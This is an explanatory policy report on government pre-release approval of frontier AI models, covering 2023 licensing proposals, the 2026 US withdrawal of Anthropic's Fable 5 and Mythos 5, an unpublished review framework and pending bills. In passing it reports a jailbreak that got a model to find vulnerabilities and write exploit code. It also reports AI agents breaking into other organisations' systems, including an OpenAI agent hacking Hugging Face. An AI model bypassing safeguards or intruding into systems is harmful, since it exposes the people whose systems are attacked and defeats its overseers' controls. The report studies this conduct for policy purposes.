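# Case-by-case approval of frontier AI releases

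## What it means to approve each AI release

Under case-by-case approval, a company that has built a highly capable AI model needs a public authority's permission before releasing it, and needs a new decision for each later model. Medicines and aircraft designs already need this kind of approval in the United States. The idea of applying it to AI entered US politics in 2023. Officials have reviewed individual models informally since June 2026, and proposed bills would replace those reviews with law.

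*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI that borrows from aircraft certification, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on the product itself. An aircraft maker agrees on a set of ground and flight tests with the Federal Aviation Administration, runs them on prototypes and, once the agency finds that the design complies, may build and sell aircraft of that design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained a comparable power over medicines after an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in 1937. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze ingredient, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required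 firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse.

### Models, weights and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how developers make one. A new model starts as random numbers and can do nothing useful. It gains its abilities through training, which adjusts those numbers as the model processes enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. The final numbers are the model's weights. They fit into what amounts to a single computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Certified Safe* estimates that training the most capable models of 2024 cost more than a hundred million dollars, but a thief who obtains the weights gets the same model without paying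 to train it.

Developers release models in two ways. In a hosted release, such as ChatGPT, users reach the model through the developer's or a cloud provider's servers and never hold the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, quickly change the model or take it offline. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Academic researchers and small firms benefit considerably from this, but the developer cannot take the weights back. Of the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks (training, filters and monitoring), the developer's filters and monitoring are not included in the download because they run on its own servers.

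The line between the two is not entirely firm. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the case among its examples of how fast capabilities spread. Hosted releases can also be partial. In a staged release, a company may begin with a few hundred trusted testers and widen access in steps, each conditional on the results of the previous one.

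### One release under six kinds of rule

Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model. Its own testers find that the model can meaningfully help an amateur break into a water utility's control systems, although the safeguards block most such requests. The company wants to open the model to paying subscribers on 1 March and publish the weights in June. Its legal obligations before each release depend on the kind of rule in force.

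Under a registration rule, the company files a form that identifies the model and the people responsible for it, and launches on 1 March. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare registration to ticking a box and say it lets the government monitor a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong. A disclosure duty goes further by requiring the company to publish, or give to officials, what it knows about the model's training data, limitations and dangers, including the finding about the water utility. The company could still launch on the planned day, and the duty would have an effect only if a customer, a journalist or an official acted on the information.

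Mandatory testing without a veto would require the company to run specified tests, or let outside testers run them, and report the results. If the tests showed that a model was alarmingly good at attacking industrial equipment, officials could raise concerns with the chief executive but could not forbid the launch.

An entity licence permits a company to carry on an activity, rather than approving each product it releases. The authority would look at the company's security, risk assessments, staff and record of reporting incidents. A licensed company in good standing could launch new models without asking again, but could lose its licence if it broke the conditions. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed something close to this in July 2023. Their bill would have required "dominant" technology platforms, those above set thresholds for users and sales, to hold a licence to operate,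 with top executives certifying compliance every year.

Under liability, nobody in government looks at the model before 1 March. If an intruder uses it in April to shut down the utility, the utility sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay. The prospect of damages gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand, but a weak one if the harm would exceed what it could pay or if nobody could trace the attack to the model. Smith attributes much of the support for licensing to the worry that some advanced systems could cause harm too severe for a rule that takes effect only afterwards.

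With case-by-case approval, the company submits its test results and planned safeguards, and cannot launch until the authority decides. The authority may agree, refuse, or agree on conditions, such as limiting access to vetted security firms for the first two months. Publishing the weights in June would need a separate decision, because the company could no longer rely on the monitoring and account closures that made the hosted version tolerable. Guha and colleagues point out that developers often update their systems, that an update can change a model's behaviour and risks, and that this matters more when a regulator approves releases than when it only collects information. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes to the hosted version amount to a new release.

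Real laws mix these types, and their names are unreliable, so the practical test is whether an authority can lawfully stop a particular release. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, as Guha and colleagues note. A "licence" that an office gives to every applicant who fills in the form would in practice be registration.

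### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing became a mainstream proposal on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about AI. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4 after more than six months of voluntary testing. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a combination of licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. Asked for specifics, he proposed a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control. He thought a threshold based on the computing used in training would be easiest to administer, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents. He said he had future systems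 in mind, not the models of that year.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, came closer to proposing case-by-case approval. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment, in which the developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency with the power to recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She argued for rules on particular uses of AI, which existing agencies could enforce, though under questioning she conceded that some tools might need a licence. The witnesses who favoured licensing meant somewhat different things by it. Altman's proposed agency would license "any effort" above the threshold, which could mean a company, a training run or a finished model.

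Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, worked the idea out more carefully that summer. They used "frontier AI" more narrowly than most people now do, to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. They argued that such models can have harmful abilities nobody predicted, be hard to control reliably once in use, and spread quickly. They thought voluntary standards would probably not be enough. A regulator with the power to fine developers would help, but only after a violation. They therefore considered requiring developers to get a licence before deploying a model widely, which they would earn by meeting safety standards, much as drug companies do.

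In their account, a deployment licence leaves a gap because thieves can take a model's weights before deployment, staff and contractors may already be using the model, and some models may never be meant for the public. Their second suggestion was therefore a licence to develop, conditional on security against theft and on a risk assessment before each training run. As precedents, they cited the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. In a footnote, they left open whether the licence should apply to the activity or to the company. They also cautioned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that premature rules could lock in poor standards or entrench the largest firms.

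In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation. It proposes an independent oversight body with which companies would register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. As worded, the framework is closer to an entity licence with registration attached, since it does not mention a separate decision on each release, though people often cite it as a plan for licensing models. *Certified Safe*, published a year later, is much more explicit about approving individual models. Any model above a computing threshold would need authorisation before training, then its own list of requirements and experiments, and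 finally a document setting out the conditions of lawful deployment.

Critics doubted that anyone was ready to run such a system. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published the week of the hearing, judged Altman's proposal not ready for use. Guha and colleagues later strengthened the objection with a comparison to crash tests, which work because engineers know what car crashes look like. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so it is hard to say what tests it should have to pass. This objection is stronger against a general certificate of safety than against a review limited to a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which is roughly what Altman had described. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, the same group's summary for Stanford's AI institute (HAI), added that the agency, criteria and tests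 would take months or years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on developers with the least money.

Political support faded before anyone could test this. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

### Why compare AI with engineered organisms

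Approval of aircraft and medicines shows how a regulator can judge a product, but those products do not multiply after they are sold. Genetically engineered organisms can reproduce and spread beyond the place where their release was permitted. Since the 1980s, regulators have let developers move them out of the laboratory in steps, with evidence from one step informing the next. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that AI which is widely accessible but very risky might suit governance like that of genetic engineering. His main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed to resume, under restrictions, experiments they had voluntarily paused. The later history of releasing engineered organisms into the open is closer to the problem of AI releases. An important limit to the comparison, which Vermeer's classification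 brings out, is that genetic engineering involves physical things that an authority can control. Model weights are a file, and someone can copy them far faster than a plant can set seed.

A few terms from that history recur. Contained use is work with an engineered organism behind physical or biological barriers, such as a sealed greenhouse or a strain that cannot survive outdoors. Deliberate release means putting the organism into the environment on purpose. It usually begins with a field trial, which is a small planting limited in area and time, under conditions meant to keep pollen and seed from escaping, and it may end in commercial sale. Regulators usually approve engineered crops by transformation event, which is one insertion of foreign DNA into a plant, together with the line bred from it. An AI model that only its developer's staff can use resembles contained use, a hosted release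 to a small group of testers resembles a field trial, and an open-weight release is more like selling seed that anyone may save and replant.

Encryption software is a second comparison, because in the 1990s the US government tried to license its export even though people could copy it like any other file. The two histories bear on whether each release of a frontier model should need its own approval, how step-by-step approval worked for organisms, and what happens to an approval requirement once the developer can no longer control copies of the weights.

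## How the United States has reviewed individual models since June 2026

No federal statute requires an American company to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 a US government order led one company to withdraw two new models three days after launch, and the government asked another company to hold back a third. By 8 July it had let all three go ahead. Officials relied on an export-control power and informal requests, although President Trump had signed an executive order at the start of June disclaiming any licensing requirement.

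### The order of 2 June

Some companies already let officials test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Under these agreements, developers can give testers a version with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had similar agreements earlier.

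The pressure for something broader came in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, traces the executive order to that announcement.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

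The benchmark is a secret process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyber operations. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. These officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

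The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It can give them access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect its trade secrets. It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from release to the partners, not from release to the public. A covered model would therefore have a staged release, first to the government, then to the selected partners and then to everyone else. The order does not specify how long the partners would have the model before the public does. It also does not have officials pass or fail the model, or specify what should happen if they find something alarming.

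A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned members of Congress that under the final order, major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so as the order is worded, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

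Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but they keep any powers they hold under other laws. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to sue if the government took 60 days instead of 30.

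### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organisations, which could use it for defensive cybersecurity through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the most detailed public record of what followed.

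Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

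Although the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, the company shut both models down for everybody, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company that already verified citizenship could have kept serving its American users.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with officials and repeated the tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

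If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular help from attackers, who could have got it elsewhere. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has published nothing to check it against. An official could also accept the comparison and still worry that a small breach might be a sign of a larger one to come. Outsiders had got past Fable 5's safeguards by the third day after launch, and Fable 5 ran on the same model that made Mythos 5 too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic replied that the breach was narrow. At the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

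Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it had made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It says the Amazon technique reached into this margin but not beyond it, and that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much useful work is affected.

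According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Yet CAISI belongs to the department that had just restricted the model over a failure of the old safeguards. This suggests that the dispute was less about the quality of the safeguards than about how serious a failure should be before the government steps in. Neither officials nor the industry had an agreed standard for that. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could discover it.

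Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. The government kept some involvement after lifting the controls. Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners, although it no longer needed an export licence to do so.

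Some of the people the order was presumably meant to help opposed it. Tech Policy Press' *Why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos export ban* describes an open letter in which a group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos asked the administration to reverse the order. It also describes alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI if Washington could cut off a model without warning.

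### The likely legal basis

The government has not published the letter or said which law it relies on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis, because the letter reportedly came from the Commerce Secretary and the Act is his department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses.

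A company can ordinarily look up in public export regulations whether its product needs a licence for a given destination. The Act also lets Commerce tell one company privately that a particular activity needs a licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds the company that receives it, and Commerce does not have to write a public rule first. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public restriction.

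Just Security wrote that this type of letter was not new but that its breadth was unprecedented. A typical chip letter names certain buyers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States, for products that no export control had restricted before. Export rules have long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains how the letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

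The power is poorly suited to the problem. The concern Anthropic reported was about software vulnerabilities, which are not obviously related to weapons of mass destruction. The letter also restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the model would have kept the same flaw and stayed open to every American user. These are reasons to doubt that the letter would be a sound basis for routine reviews, but they do not show that it was unlawful.

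It was also a reversal, since Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI export rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. Just Security argued that an administration unwilling to write general safety rules might have no tool except private, one-off directives. Commerce did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, and some suspected retaliation because of the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

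### GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but began with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at their request. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

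The sequence resembles the one in the June order, with officials getting access first and partners second, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework. OpenAI also waited 12 days for a decision on when it could move from partner access to public release, a step that section 3 of the order does not call for.

OpenAI described a request rather than an order, and in principle it could have refused. It is harder to judge how free it felt to do so. Its rival had lost two products because of a letter from the Commerce Secretary two weeks earlier, and most of that rival's users still had no access to its most capable model on the day of OpenAI's launch. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. That is a reasonable inference, but Altman's message shows only that he was reluctant, not what he feared would happen if OpenAI refused.

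### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

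Outsiders' information comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which the table compares with the published order.

| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
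| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Who takes part | The NSA's director designates covered models after consulting others | Officials from various parts of the administration review them |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a version close to the one for release |
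| Security during review | Protection of confidential information and intellectual property | Limits on employees' access, high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials choose them together | Selection unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The security terms partly address the risk of theft and misuse before release, which the licensing proposals of 2023 raised. Asking for a nearly finished version also makes sense, since tests on an early one might reveal little about the product that customers receive. But it means the developer has already spent most of the money by the time officials see the model, and any delay falls just before the planned launch.

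The definition of a covered model is the weakest part of the arrangement. One person told Axios that it amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That is little help to a company slightly behind the frontier, though it might be enough for a developer everyone agrees is there. Many firms with less advanced systems appeared likely to be left out. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

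Participants had seen a draft of the framework and sent back changes, but at the August meeting the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In September, companies were still asking how to approach the government and who would review their models. The same article found that the framework has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. Such harm had already occurred by then, when an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

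More than one report describes the exclusion of open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy. It also notes that open models did not yet match the top American ones, which may be part of the reason for the exemption. The exemption also spares officials a case they could not have settled the way they settled Fable 5, because, as Leicht points out in *Locked Down*, classifiers offer no lasting protection once users hold the weights. It therefore leaves the releases that are hardest to recall outside the review.

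In September advocacy groups asked the White House to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see it while working on its own legislation. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it. A month later *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters especially to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. Without the text, the public cannot tell whether a developer may share a new model with British testers before American testers have finished.

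### The September accord and the SI Force

The administration's next step was about companies rather than individual models. On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised to establish:

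1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

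The accord's language about breaking into systems came after Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The accord covers more dangers than the June order, whose benchmark is purely cyber, and it applies from training onwards. But it does not require companies to show a model to anyone in government or wait for an answer. Its terms are close to the conditions an entity licence might carry, but a company that breaks them has no licence to lose. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

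On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, to lead the government's work on AI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

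The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Each company must form its internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Semafor report cited in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. For now, the auditors report to the board of the company that hired them, but under a later approval system, a regulator with few technical staff might want to rely on their findings.

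### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

The administration's formal position is that it does not license AI models. It states this most clearly in Section 3(c) of the June order, and later remarks are consistent with that position. At the signing of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls the system voluntary "in name only". It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

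Several facts support the official description. The order does not require anyone to submit a model, and the accord adds no regulatory requirement. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 launch mentions no government clearance beforehand, and the government intervened only after learning of a specific failure. The episode therefore looks more like a product recall than the approval of a new medicine.

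The critics' case depends on what happened after Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic then needed a licence for much of its business with the two models, and it used the word "approval" for the decision of 26 June. OpenAI later held back a model at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed. The Center is a partisan source, and its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, so the two pieces should not count as independent support. But his main facts come largely from the companies' own statements. In July, the non-partisan Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model would affect other companies' compliance with a voluntary scheme.

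"De facto licensing" therefore describes the four weeks from 12 June to 8 July fairly well. Officials decided, one model at a time, who could use it and when, and at least for Anthropic they had a legal power to enforce the decision. It is less clear that the term fits the months since August. The review is testing without a veto if companies now submit their models willingly and release them after 30 days whatever officials think, but it is approval in practice if they wait for a favourable answer because of what happened in June. The published order is consistent with both possibilities, and the framework that might show which is correct is secret.

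The summer's events led both Anthropic and its defenders at the Center to call for legislation. Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

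## What an approval law has to specify

By early December 2026 members of Congress had written several bills that would give the government a clear legal power to stop a frontier model, which the White House's voluntary framework lacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (press release, Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July bill and the revision differ enough to need separate treatment. Bills lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on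 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

The bills disagree on a few drafting choices. Some that look like matters of definition can determine whether a company needs one permission a year or dozens.

### Which models the law covers

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is the easiest threshold to apply. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts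 and know whether the law will apply. The July text also adds the developer's later fine-tuning to the total, so a company cannot avoid the law by splitting one large training run into two.

Compute measures how much work goes into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. If engineers learn to train the same model with half the compute, the total drops to 6 × 10²⁵ and the law no longer covers the model, though it is just as capable. The July bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt harmless models that exceed the threshold, but could not extend the law to dangerous models that need less compute.

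A capability threshold is closer to the actual concern. Executive Order 14409 uses one for hacking, and Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities", according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested, so the law also needs a rule for which models must be tested. It could use a compute threshold for that, then use the test results to determine which models need approval. "Most advanced" is also a relative standard, so a model that needed approval in June might no longer be among the most advanced by December, without having become any safer.

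*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban superintelligence. Companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define "advanced", could move the threshold as the technology changed, and would have complete access to permit holders' data centres and systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Because the permits would apply to development, a company would need one long before it had a model to release.

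The third common test is company size, which is mainly meant to spare small firms. The Great American AI Act, a draft that circulated in June, put its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Even its basic "frontier developer" category required revenue above $50 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with state laws that apply a revenue test only to large developers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the draft's revenue tests would miss a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

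The July FRONTIER bill only partly addressed this. It dropped the revenue test from the basic category and added a spending test to the higher ones. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that spends $10 billion but has no revenue avoids the heavier duties. Requiring either condition instead would cover that laboratory, but also some profitable firms that spend little on AI and have trained one model above the compute threshold.

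### What exactly gets approved

The number of approvals a company needs depends on what the law treats as the thing approved. For example, a company might make four changes in four months, all on its own servers. In March it launches a base model as a general assistant. In April it adds a version fine-tuned (trained further on specialised examples) to find flaws in banks' software. In May it updates the filter that screens questions about pathogens. In June it connects the assistant to a tool that operates laboratory robots.

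| Unit of approval | Base model | Fine-tuned version | Filter update | Tool connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Particular use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| System with its safeguards and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Model weights are the clearest unit to approve, because it is easy to check whether two files are identical. But if only the weights needed approval, a company could later switch off its pathogen filter without permission. The authority would also have to treat Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one product because they share an underlying model, even though Anthropic thought only Fable 5 had enough safeguards for general sale.

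Approving the whole system avoids that mistake but treats each repair as a new product that needs its own approval. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon jailbreak, it was changing the safeguards. Under a strict version of this rule, it would have had to leave the weaker safeguards in place or take the model down until officials approved the better ones. If every decision took the 30 days that the White House framework allows, the four changes in the example would need 120 days of review in total. Companies that run large hosted services have reason to adjust their filters far more often than once every four months.

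Approval by use suits a tool with a narrow purpose, but "general assistant" is hardly a use, and customers will find purposes the developer never listed. Either the authority approves the assistant for everything, which makes later decisions about particular uses somewhat artificial, or the number of approvals grows with every new kind of customer.

Approving a whole model family at once is the least burdensome option. Regulators usually treat crops this way, approving a transformation event together with the plants bred from it. This makes sense only if the descendants resemble the parent in the ways that matter. Fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill or weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so an authority would want to review a descendant like the April version.

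The unit of approval can also include how a model reaches its users. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball defines four "distribution modes": publishing the weights, publishing them with the code and training data, serving the model from the company's own computers, and putting it on users' devices. If approval covered only one mode, publishing the March model's weights in July would need another decision even if the weights hadn't changed.

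The July FRONTIER bill is more flexible. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The laboratory robots would probably qualify, and the filter update probably would not unless it made the filter much weaker. The bank version is harder to classify because the definition concerns deployment and the change was in training. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

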